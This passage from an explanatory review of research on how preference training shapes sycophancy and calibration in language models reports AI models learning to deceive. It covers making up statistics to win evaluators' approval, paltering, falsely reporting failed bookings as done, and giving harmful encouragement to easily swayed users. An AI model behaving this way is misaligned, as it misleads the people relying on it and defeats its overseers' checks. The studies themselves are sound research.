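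| Training | Everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Professional knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 20.8 | 46.1 | 43.1 |
| Ordinary PPO | 17.3 | 42.5 | 40.8 |
| Ordinary PPO, some prompts asking for confidence | 22.2 | 54.8 | 49.5 |
| PPO-M | 12.1 | 39.9 | 38.5 |
| PPO-C | 4.6 | 34.9 | 33.2 |

Ordinary PPO lowered Llama 3's calibration error on four of six benchmarks, although Leng and colleagues conclude that it worsens calibration. For Mistral 7B, the other model they trained, it raised the error on five of the six, by less than two points each time. The prompts in ordinary PPO didn't ask for a confidence rating, so the reward model had few ratings to reward. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts did ask for one, Llama 3 was worse calibrated after PPO than before it on five of the six benchmarks. The reward model had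 the same bias in both runs, but the bias visibly harmed calibration only when prompts regularly asked for a rating.

A model's calibration error can also fall without the model becoming less confident. On math problems with step-by-step reasoning, ordinary PPO raised Llama 3's accuracy from 55% to 74% and cut its calibration error from 44 to 26 points. Accuracy and error add up to nearly 100 both before and after training, which suggests that the model's stated confidence stayed close to 100% while its accuracy improved. To find out whether training makes advice more comforting, researchers have to compare the same model at different stages of training, as Yang and colleagues did by running ELEPHANT on every released checkpoint of three training pipelines.

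The last two rows of the table are Leng and colleagues' remedies. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model on copies of existing preference pairs with confidence ratings attached. The preferred reply should score higher with high confidence than with low, and the rejected reply should score higher with low confidence. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts each score during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

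Here *r* is the reply's score without its confidence rating, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. At a stated confidence of 0.9, a reply that scores one point above average gains 0.8, and a reply that scores one point below average loses 0.8.

Both methods reduced calibration error with little or no loss in general quality. But on CommonsenseQA, the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than after ordinary PPO (0.56 and 0.58, compared with 0.58, where 0.5 is chance). The models mostly became less confident in right and wrong answers alike.

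Neither method requires anyone to know the right answer, which makes both easy to use. PPO-M treats the preferred reply as correct, and PPO-C treats an above-average score as a sign that the reply is correct. These assumptions are reasonable when raters can recognize a correct answer. On the restaurant question, if raters preferred the reassuring reply, either method would train the model to reassure the investor more confidently.

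## Experiments that train models on approval

Researchers can test how approval affects a model by training one on it. Most of these experiments use small models and simulated users. Two companies have also described the results of training large models partly on real users' reactions.

### Answers that people had little time to check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder to catch. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a second model wrote a program to solve a problem. Both models had 7 billion parameters.

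The researchers trained the question-answering model with PPO, once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments and once with a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

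People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs judged right, before and after |
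|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct than before. In the first row, the readers did worse than a coin toss.

The readers used their full three minutes with both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so neither group was trying less hard. But the trained model argued more consistently, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In an answer about open-access journals, it made up economic statistics, which an evaluator gave as a reason for agreeing. One of the trained model's programs passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

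As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were correct. Correctness improved, and the rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

### The missing passage

The task-specific reward model's inputs, which Wen and colleagues list in an appendix, were the question, the answer options, and the language model's answer and argument, but not the passage. A reward model with only these inputs can learn which arguments sound right, but it can't check them against the passage.

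Other researchers later re-examined the code and argued that this made the experiment a poor guide to ordinary training. They found that the general reward model hadn't received the passage either. The policy had seen only the opening of each passage, which wasn't enough to settle the question in almost nine cases out of ten. They repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and had it reason before choosing. Accuracy rose to about 70%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

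The original team replied that they had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article.

The objection seriously weakens the claim that this was a standard training pipeline, because a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about documents would give it access to them. But the rerun covered only one of the three setups, and without human evaluators it can't show whether the retrained model's remaining errors had also become more convincing. The criticism applies less to the programming result, although about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short there too.

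The flawed setup is arguably more relevant to advice that nobody can check. The reward came from a judge that couldn't verify the answer, the model often had no way to know it, and training made the arguments more persuasive but not more accurate. A rater and an assistant considering the restaurant are in a similar position because neither has seen the lease. However, a real assistant can ask about the lease or admit that it doesn't know, while the model in this experiment had to pick an answer and defend it.

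### When admitting ignorance costs approval

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied models that could admit ignorance. Their simulated shopping assistant had information about three products, while the customer saw only the prices and asked about a feature. The researchers varied whether the assistant's information on the cheapest product listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or didn't mention it. They compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

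| Assistant's information about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the information was missing, the assistant acknowledged this 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% afterward. An older 7-billion-parameter Llama model changed in much the same way.

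In one conversation, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before training, the assistant explained that two of the listings didn't specify the panel type and the third wasn't OLED. After training, it told the customer that the two models with unspecified panels could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colors.

The paper takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to the truth. To measure this indifference, Liang and colleagues define a Bullshit Index:

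index = 1 − |r|

r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between what a model believes and what it claims. The researchers estimated belief by asking the model a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it gave to "true". The average belief is μ₁ for statements the model claims are true and μ₀ for those it claims are false. The spread of beliefs is σ, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. An index of 1 means claims have no linear relationship to beliefs. A low index means claims follow beliefs closely or systematically reverse them, as a consistent liar's would. Training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

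The index can also rise just because a model makes claims more readily. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it claims that a statement is true whenever its belief is above 0.5. Lowering that threshold to 0.1 raises the index from 0.13 to 0.48, even though the model's beliefs still determine every claim. So the measured increase could reflect indifference to the truth, a lower standard for good news, or both, and a customer would be misled in each case.

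The share of replies that evaluators gave a perfect satisfaction score rose by 48%, to more than 80%. Paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, rose by 57.8% and became more harmful to the people who relied on it. The reassuring reply about the restaurant similarly mentions the skilled cook and the trusted friend but leaves out the share of the savings at risk.

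Two findings limit how far this result extends. On two benchmarks outside the shop, paltering and three other kinds of misleading language rose by only about 4% to 10%. The labels came from an AI judge that usually matched the majority of human labelers, but those labelers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

The paper reports that training increased positive claims significantly more when the truth was unknown (64 points) than when it was bad news (56 points), but the difference is not large. The assistant often misled customers even when it had the right answer, so the customers' inability to check probably mattered more than the assistant's ignorance.

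### Users who are easy to please

Both of these experiments averaged approval across the people giving it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when only a few users reward bad advice. They trained Llama 3 8B on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, using a method related to DPO that doesn't need paired answers.

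In one setting, simulated users described a harmful habit and wanted encouragement. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the model soon learned to give it, despite its earlier safety training. The researchers then made most users reward sound advice instead. A short description in each conversation hinted at whether the user was independent or easily convinced. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice.

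A minority that small would barely change the result if the model couldn't tell users apart, just as the smaller group was outvoted in the example with informed and uninformed raters. But the formula for the best policy applies to each prompt separately. If a prompt reveals what kind of user is asking, as when an investor writes "please tell me I'm not crazy," the reward for that prompt reflects that user's tastes, undiluted by the other 98% of users.

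Such targeting is hard to detect. When 2% of users were easy to please, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data during training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior.

Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations before training worked better in some settings but backfired in a booking task. Without the filter, the assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through, much like the agent in Lang and colleagues' example that hides error messages. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of booking.

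Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful behavior, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. They argue that a few would be enough. They also point out that a model usually has no information about the hired rater who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor the answer to that person. This makes the experiment a stronger warning about training on users' ratings than about ordinary preference data.

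### Smaller effects and a null result

Training on approval has done less damage in some other experiments. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models of about 8 billion parameters write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of texts, and El and Zou fine-tuned the models on the winning texts. One version of the training also taught the models to predict the audience's comments.

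Undesirable content, such as false product claims and disinformation, increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. Most of the false claims were rare to begin with, although El and Zou emphasize the relative increases, one of which was 188.6%. Misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about 9 pitches to 15 in a test of 1,024 products. That model's pitches beat the originals only 50.08% of the time, so the extra misrepresentation brought almost no advantage. Disinformation in the other model's social media posts fell, even though the simulated audience liked the new posts better.

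The results suggest that a developer who watches only the win rate could miss a rise or fall in honesty, though they don't suggest that approval and honesty always conflict. When real people compared product descriptions from one model, the trained version won 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so at least some of what the simulated customers rewarded also appealed to humans.

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, looked for damage to calibration and found none that was statistically significant. He trained Qwen3-8B on trivia questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing and 0.2 for a neutral reply, lost 1 for disagreeing, and could earn up to 0.5 more for words such as "definitely". Sahoo then measured its calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

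| Model | Calibration error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

The calibration error of the model trained to agree was 0.006 higher than that of the original model (p = 0.38) and 0.005 higher than that of the model fine-tuned on correct answers (p = 0.41). Differences at least this large would arise by chance about 40% of the time. The data don't establish the consistent trend toward worse calibration that Sahoo describes, and the "collapse" in the paper's title didn't happen. After a standard statistical correction, the model trained to agree was better calibrated than the original, with an error of 0.042 compared with 0.060.

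The experiment doesn't rule out harm either. By Sahoo's rough estimate, detecting a difference of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The training may also have been too weak. The wrong answers came from other trivia questions, so one user suggested Keanu Reeves as the painter of *The Dance Class*, and the original model corrected the user. If a model rarely agrees with wrong answers, the algorithm has few agreeable replies to reward.

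Sahoo also measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to options A to D, with no user present. A model could learn to sound certain in conversation without those probabilities changing much. Leng and colleagues, who measured the confidence models stated in words, did find worse calibration when training prompts regularly asked for a rating.

### Training on real users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more realistic experiment at Meta. The researchers trained a reward model on whether users of the company's chatbot had reacted to a message with a heart. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. They chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week.

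The researchers then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7), safety (0.3) and hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. Hearts rose by 9.7% at the 0.1 weight and 28% at the 0.3 weight, compared with the version that had no heart reward. Because hearts are so rare, even the larger increase is perhaps three extra hearts per ten thousand messages.

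Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell as the weight on hearts rose, and safety scores fell in both versions. The most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone. With too much optimization, the model began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often give hearts when saying goodbye. The heart reward model sometimes penalized appropriate refusals.

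Han and colleagues consider the lower weight a good balance, and warn against using the heart score alone to decide which models to release. Their results show that training on real approval can change a large model's manner at modest weights. But warmth is different from reassurance, and they didn't test whether the model became more willing to approve of bad plans.

Users noticed that OpenAI's April 2025 update had made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which had made replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its second, published on May 2, attributed the problem to a new reward based on users' ratings and to other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI added that the model's memory of past conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence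 of a broad effect.

Some invented numbers show how a new signal can overwhelm an older one that was working. Suppose the main reward scores a challenge to the restaurant plan 0.4 above reassurance, while the reward based on users' ratings scores reassurance 1.5 above a challenge. The developer gives the users' ratings a share w of the total weight, so the combined gap in favor of reassurance is

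1.5w − 0.4(1 − w)

The gap turns positive when w, the weight on users' ratings, passes about 0.21. If the base model reassures 30% of the time and β is 5, the trained model reassures about 5% of the time when w is 0, 13% when it is 0.1, and 50% when it is 0.3. The main reward is equally accurate in all three cases, but when w is 0.3, users' ratings outweigh it.

OpenAI's tests were poorly suited to catching this. None of the evaluations it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. Expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The trial with a small group of users relied on measures such as ratings and usage, so it partly measured the same user approval that the company had trained the model to win.

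Within two days of the release, the company concluded that the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt as a stopgap, then withdrew the update. Afterward, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let behavior problems block a release even when metrics look good, and invite some users to test models early. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a primary focus.

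OpenAI also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is still a form of approval, but it may be a better one, because a year later the investor would know whether the restaurant had survived.

### Artificial and realistic training

The most artificial experiments produced some of the largest effects. In the simulated shop, where immediate satisfaction was the training goal, false claims about missing features rose by more than 50 percentage points. Meta combined a reward for hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and the reported changes were mostly in tone. Combining rewards probably gives companies some protection against the effects of training on approval, provided the other rewards give bad advice low scores. On a question like the restaurant one, a helpfulness reward may offer little protection if it was trained on the judgments of people who couldn't check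 the answer.

These results are hard to compare directly, though, because the studies measured different things. Liang and colleagues counted false claims, Meta reported hearts and reward scores, and OpenAI described the sycophancy in its update without giving a rate. A realistic experiment could have caused just as many false reassurances without anyone counting them.

Model size doesn't explain the pattern either. Most of the controlled experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but Williams and colleagues found the same kinds of harm in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion. Meta's 70-billion-parameter model learned to say goodbye affectionately to get hearts, and GPT-4o was one of the leading models of its time. A more capable model can give more correct answers, which helps if the reward distinguishes them from wrong ones. Otherwise, greater capability might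 just make the model better at pleasing people.

None of these studies shows how much preference training contributes to the comfort that an ordinary assistant gives users. For GPT-4o, the most direct test would be to retrain the April update without the users' ratings and compare how the two versions answer the same requests for advice.

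## Comparisons of models across training stages

Outside researchers can't retrain GPT-4o, but some developers of open models publish a checkpoint, or copy of the model, after every stage of training. Researchers can ask each checkpoint the same questions and see when a behavior appears. If a model already reassures the restaurant investor after supervised fine-tuning, preference training can't be the only cause.

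### Early results that disagreed

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models side with the user's opinions. They found that large pretrained models already did, and that RLHF neither increased the tendency nor removed it, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026).

In 2023, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's models and got a very different result. The base model davinci sided with the user 49% of the time on two-option questions, about what guessing would give. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, did so 93% of the time. But text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated answers without reinforcement learning, did so 95% of the time. Anthropic may already have trained Perez and colleagues' starting model to imitate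 a polite, helpful assistant, in which case it was not a pure base model.

The results also depend on the test. Sharma and colleagues followed a 52-billion-parameter model from Perez and colleagues' study through its reinforcement learning. The model became more likely to tailor feedback to the user's taste and to change factual answers to match the user's beliefs, but how often it repeated users' mistakes showed no clear trend.

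### Three open pipelines

Yang and colleagues tested every released checkpoint of Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), Tülu 3 (8 billion) and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. They used three benchmarks:

- SycEval asks math and medical questions and then argues for a wrong answer, sometimes with a made-up citation. The score is the share of these attempts that turn a right answer into a wrong one.
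- The opinion test comes from Perez and colleagues. A user describes their background and beliefs and asks which side the model takes. A score of 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT measures how far replies protect the user's self-image, for example through emotional validation.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
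| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

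In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The average change across all nine was an increase of about 0.3 points.

The comforting style seems to come from fine-tuning. On ELEPHANT's open-ended advice questions, Olmo 3's base model validated the user's emotions in 47% of its coherent replies, compared with 84% after fine-tuning and 89% after DPO. The base figure is less reliable, though, because only about a third of the base model's replies were coherent.

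The 92% figure slightly understates the effect of preference training, because it measures every score from zero. On the opinion test, where 50% is neutral, Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above neutral after fine-tuning and 42.0 points above after DPO. Measured from neutral, fine-tuning accounts for 83% of the lean toward the user. Most of the increase from DPO was on philosophical questions, where agreement rose from 77% to 90%.

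The ELEPHANT average also leaves out some large changes, in both directions. Yang and colleagues ran the benchmark's test on Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. After DPO, the share of replies using indirect language rose from 66% to 84% for Olmo 3 and from 67% to 83% for Tülu 3. But Olmo 3 accepted the writer's framing less often, in 70.5% of replies, down from 87.7%. DPO apparently made Olmo 3 gentler in manner but more willing to question the user's account.

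Yang and colleagues averaged four of the benchmark's seven measures for open-ended replies. Averaging all seven changes Tülu 3's small decrease into an increase of about 1.6 points. Preference training would then have raised the score in five of the nine comparisons, though the average effect would still be small.

Late in training, the largest increase in Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses no raters. This stage raised agreement by 11.7 points, compared with 2.2 for DPO. It isn't clear why rewards for checkable answers had this effect.

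### What the training data can explain

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They used 450 questions from the opinion test to find a direction in each model's internal representation that corresponds to agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues used much the same method for hedging in reward models.

To check whether the direction affected behavior, the researchers added it to the models' activations as the models answered 20 requests for approval, including one from a user who planned to invest a student loan in rare sneakers. An AI judge scored the answers for sycophancy on a 100-point scale. The score rose from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 for Olmo 3.

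The researchers then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated the direction. Fine-tuning data and preference data scored about the same in SmolLM3. Preference data scored higher in Olmo 3, and fine-tuning data scored higher in Tülu 3. But training used 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference pairs, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all fine-tuning sets. Yang and colleagues conclude that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during fine-tuning.

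The dataset scores are the weakest part of Yang and colleagues' case. Olmo 3's three highest-scoring datasets contain math problems and Python code. A typical example, in which a beef farmer named Mr. Johnson weighs his cattle to check a news report, involves no flattery. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring text tends to include named people and words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly reflect a cheerful style.

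DPO learns from the difference between the two answers in a preference pair, so volume is also a poor guide to what a model learns from these pairs. In all three families, preferred answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction than rejected ones.

Blank, Ying and colleagues showed how much that difference can matter in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the study in which Olmo 3 abandoned more correct answers after DPO. In half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. After training on these pairs alone, Olmo 3 gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers used the same texts but swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, Olmo 3 gave in 0.6% of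 the time.

They repeated the training with 15 pairs of writers. The trained model's sycophancy followed

ln(s₊ / s₋)

where s₊ is how often the writer of the preferred answers gives in to objections, and s₋ is the same rate for the writer of the rejected answers. This quantity explained 76% of the variation between the trained models. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase that DPO did.

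The researchers removed the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy from the data, but sycophancy did not change, even though the same filtering method had worked for another unwanted behavior. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing writers that are about equally sycophantic.

### How firmly an answer is held

Yao and colleagues argue that counting changed answers mixes up two things. A model may keep its answer because it gives the user's claim little weight, or because it was very sure to begin with. They separate the two using the probabilities that a model gives to the options in a multiple-choice question:

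gap = ln(probability of the model's own answer) − ln(probability of the claimed answer)

push = gap before the claim − gap after the claim

The gap measures how strongly the model favors its original answer, and the push measures how far the claim moves the model toward the claimed answer. The model can switch to the claimed answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 20%, and that further training changes these to 95% and 1%. The log odds of the right answer over the wrong one rise from ln 3, or about 1.1, to about 4.6. A user's claim that shifts the log odds by 2 toward the wrong answer would overturn the base model's answer but not the trained model's. Counting changed answers would therefore make the trained model look more independent, even though both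 models gave the claim the same weight.

The researchers applied this to 13 checkpoints with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from five model lineages. Training after the base stage multiplied the typical gap between a model's top two answers by 2 to 20, usually with little change in accuracy. Within each model, a claim shifted firmly held and loosely held answers by fairly similar amounts, so whether an answer changed depended mostly on how firmly it had been held.

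Every base model already gave some weight to claims in the prompt, and more to those from credible sources. A professor's claim moved the models further than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues compared ten such pairs of claims across the lineages and four datasets. In 196 of 200 cases, the same claim had the stronger effect on both the base model and its released descendant. Some of the effect comes from mentioning an option at all rather than from deference, since "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

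The results were different in conversation, where the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models kept most of their answers and almost all of the ones they had held firmly. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones.

When the user instead replied "I think the answer is B", naming a wrong option, models trained beyond the base stage switched to it 61% to 100% of the time. The same sentence placed before the question changed only 12% to 52% of their answers. Olmo 2 switched away from all of its firmest answers after fine-tuning and after each later stage. Qwen2.5's released model switched away from only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so training an assistant doesn't inevitably produce this behavior.

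In the restaurant conversation, the investor might raise a similar objection by answering the assistant's warning about the savings with "I don't think that's right." This reply contains no new fact about the lease or the budget, so the assistant has no reason to withdraw the warning.

The models already tended to give in to objections that came without a reason after fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the fine-tuned checkpoint gave in most often, and DPO reduced the rate. In the Olmo 2 lineage, the rate rose at every stage.

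### Why the reports conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different behaviors, so results that seem to conflict can both be right. Perez and colleagues put the user's opinion in the prompt and found that pretrained models tended to agree with it. Blank and colleagues had users object after the model answered and found that agreement with the user increased during preference training.

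The distinction also affects how to read Yang and colleagues' SycEval scores. Half of the attempts to influence the model's answer came after it had first answered, and half came before the question in a fresh prompt, so the score averages the two behaviors that Yao and colleagues separate. All the attempts also named a wrong answer, which may be why base models scored so high on SycEval but mostly kept their answers when an objection didn't name one.

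In all three studies, preference training made Olmo models more likely to abandon correct answers and Tülu 3 less likely to. The preference data may explain the difference. When Blank and colleagues rebuilt Tülu 3's preference pairs with responses written by the two Qwen models, the rate at which Tülu 3 gave in more than doubled from its level after fine-tuning. With the original pairs, the rate fell slightly.

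The results in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) are harder to fit with the other comparisons. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's wrong guess, an irrelevant fact or a fake earlier answer. In four of five model families, the base model made at most 4% as many switches to the wrong answer as the released model. Llama 3.1's base model switched 11 times, and its released version about 5,950 times.

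Gupta and colleagues attribute this to "alignment tuning", by which they mean all training after pretraining. When they tested Olmo 2 stage by stage, the rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after fine-tuning, before any preference training.

Yao and colleagues regard these results as compatible with their own, because Gupta and colleagues counted changed answers without adjusting for how firmly models held their original answers. This explanation is incomplete, because base models hold their answers less firmly and so should switch more often. They did in Yao and colleagues' single-message tests, but Gupta and colleagues found that base models switched less often. Gupta and colleagues used more kinds of cue and different prompts. These differences might explain the conflicting results, but neither study establishes that they do.

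Other evidence also counts against a clean split. Yao and colleagues cite work by Genadi and colleagues in which base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters gave in to a bare challenge about half the time. When a user named an alternative in conversation, Llama 3.1's base model changed about half of its answers, however firmly it had held them.

### Whose preferences the models learned

As far as the published recipes show, none of Yang and colleagues' three models learned from human comparisons during preference training, although they describe that stage as learning from pairs that people have annotated. Olmo 3's data consisted of 125,000 pairs from two Qwen models, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged and 10,000 synthetic conversations. An AI judge also chose the preferred answers for Tülu 3, and SmolLM3 used Tülu 3's pairs along with answers from the same two Qwen models.

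The study provides good evidence that these preference stages added little sycophancy on average, but it can't show how much training on human ratings would have added. Sharma and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter model offers more direct evidence, since its reward model learned partly from human comparisons. Some kinds of sycophancy rose during the model's training.

In a small check on human preferences, Yang and colleagues scored about 1,000 pairs of Reddit replies on the sycophancy direction. The reply that users had voted for scored higher in only about 52% of pairs. But people voting on replies to someone else's post may not be much like raters or advice-seekers, and it is doubtful that the direction measures sycophancy well.

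Fine-tuning may also pass on the effects of other models' preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other companies' preference-trained models wrote much of the fine-tuning data. If a chatbot learned from raters to soothe people and then wrote example answers, a new model trained on those answers would learn the same habit by imitation. In a stage-by-stage comparison, the habit would appear to come from fine-tuning.

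The training data contain a hint of this. In Tülu 3, the average fine-tuning example scored +0.014 on the sycophancy direction, while two human-written datasets, No Robots and OpenAssistant, scored −0.012 and −0.020. But people and models write differently in many ways, and the direction seems to respond to style. A better test would fine-tune one copy of a base model on human-written answers and another on a chatbot's answers to the same prompts.

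Even base models may have this influence. In Gupta and colleagues' study, only Qwen2.5's base model switched answers more often than its released version. Qwen's developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to the switching, though they couldn't test it.

Nearly all of these checkpoints have 8 billion parameters or fewer, which further limits the comparisons. However, Yao and colleagues ran their single-message test on models of up to 72 billion parameters. Training after the base stage made the larger models firmer too, though claims still swayed them.

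### Hidden uncertainty across stages

Besides agreeing with users, a model can make them comfortable by hiding its doubts or by answering before asking for missing facts. None of the three benchmarks tests for either behavior. ELEPHANT counts hedged language as sycophantic, so a model could improve its score by sounding surer than it should. Shaikh and colleagues provide the closest comparison across training stages for questions and clarification. They found that older Llama models checked their understanding less often after preference training.

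OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is the usual evidence that post-training damages calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. But comparing only a pretrained model with the finished one can't show which stage caused the damage.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares training stages within one series of models built on Mistral 7B. The base model and the fine-tuned version were both better calibrated than the version that also went through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and fine-tuning use a "proper" objective, meaning that a model does best by matching the true probabilities, while DPO's objective is not proper.

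The formula for the best policy shows how this could happen. Suppose a model gives an answer 70% of the time and is right 70% of the time when it does. If that answer scores 1 point above the alternative and the optimization pressure β is 2 (0.5 in DPO's notation, where β is the reciprocal), training multiplies the answer's odds by exp(2 × 1), or about 7.4. The model now gives the answer about 95% of the time, though its knowledge hasn't changed. Yao and colleagues' firmness results are consistent with this, since preference training widened the gap in both Olmo 2 and Tülu 3, but fine-tuning had already widened it in both.

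Other results show the opposite. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the released versions of Qwen3 were better calibrated than their base models at every size tested, and that their confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. The study compared only the start and end of training, so preference training may have helped, or it may have done harm that another stage offset. Leng and colleagues' experiments with PPO were similarly mixed.

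The test format may account for some of the differences. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in chat format, so the format itself could have caused the overconfidence. Yao and colleagues tested their models with and without the chat format and found that part of the extra firmness in Qwen2.5 and Mistral depended on it.

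Most of these studies measured confidence from probabilities on questions with known answers, whereas the restaurant investor sees only the words of the reply.

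## Studies of people taking advice

The last of the four claims behind the suspicion of preference-based training is that users who get comforting answers make worse decisions. For the investor, this depends on whether those words change the decision. To test the claim, researchers have to give people different advice and see what they decide. The same experiments can show whether people prefer comfort when the advice is for them, which matters because some companies train on users' own ratings. Two large experiments from 2026 seem to give opposite answers to both questions.

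### How much more often models approve

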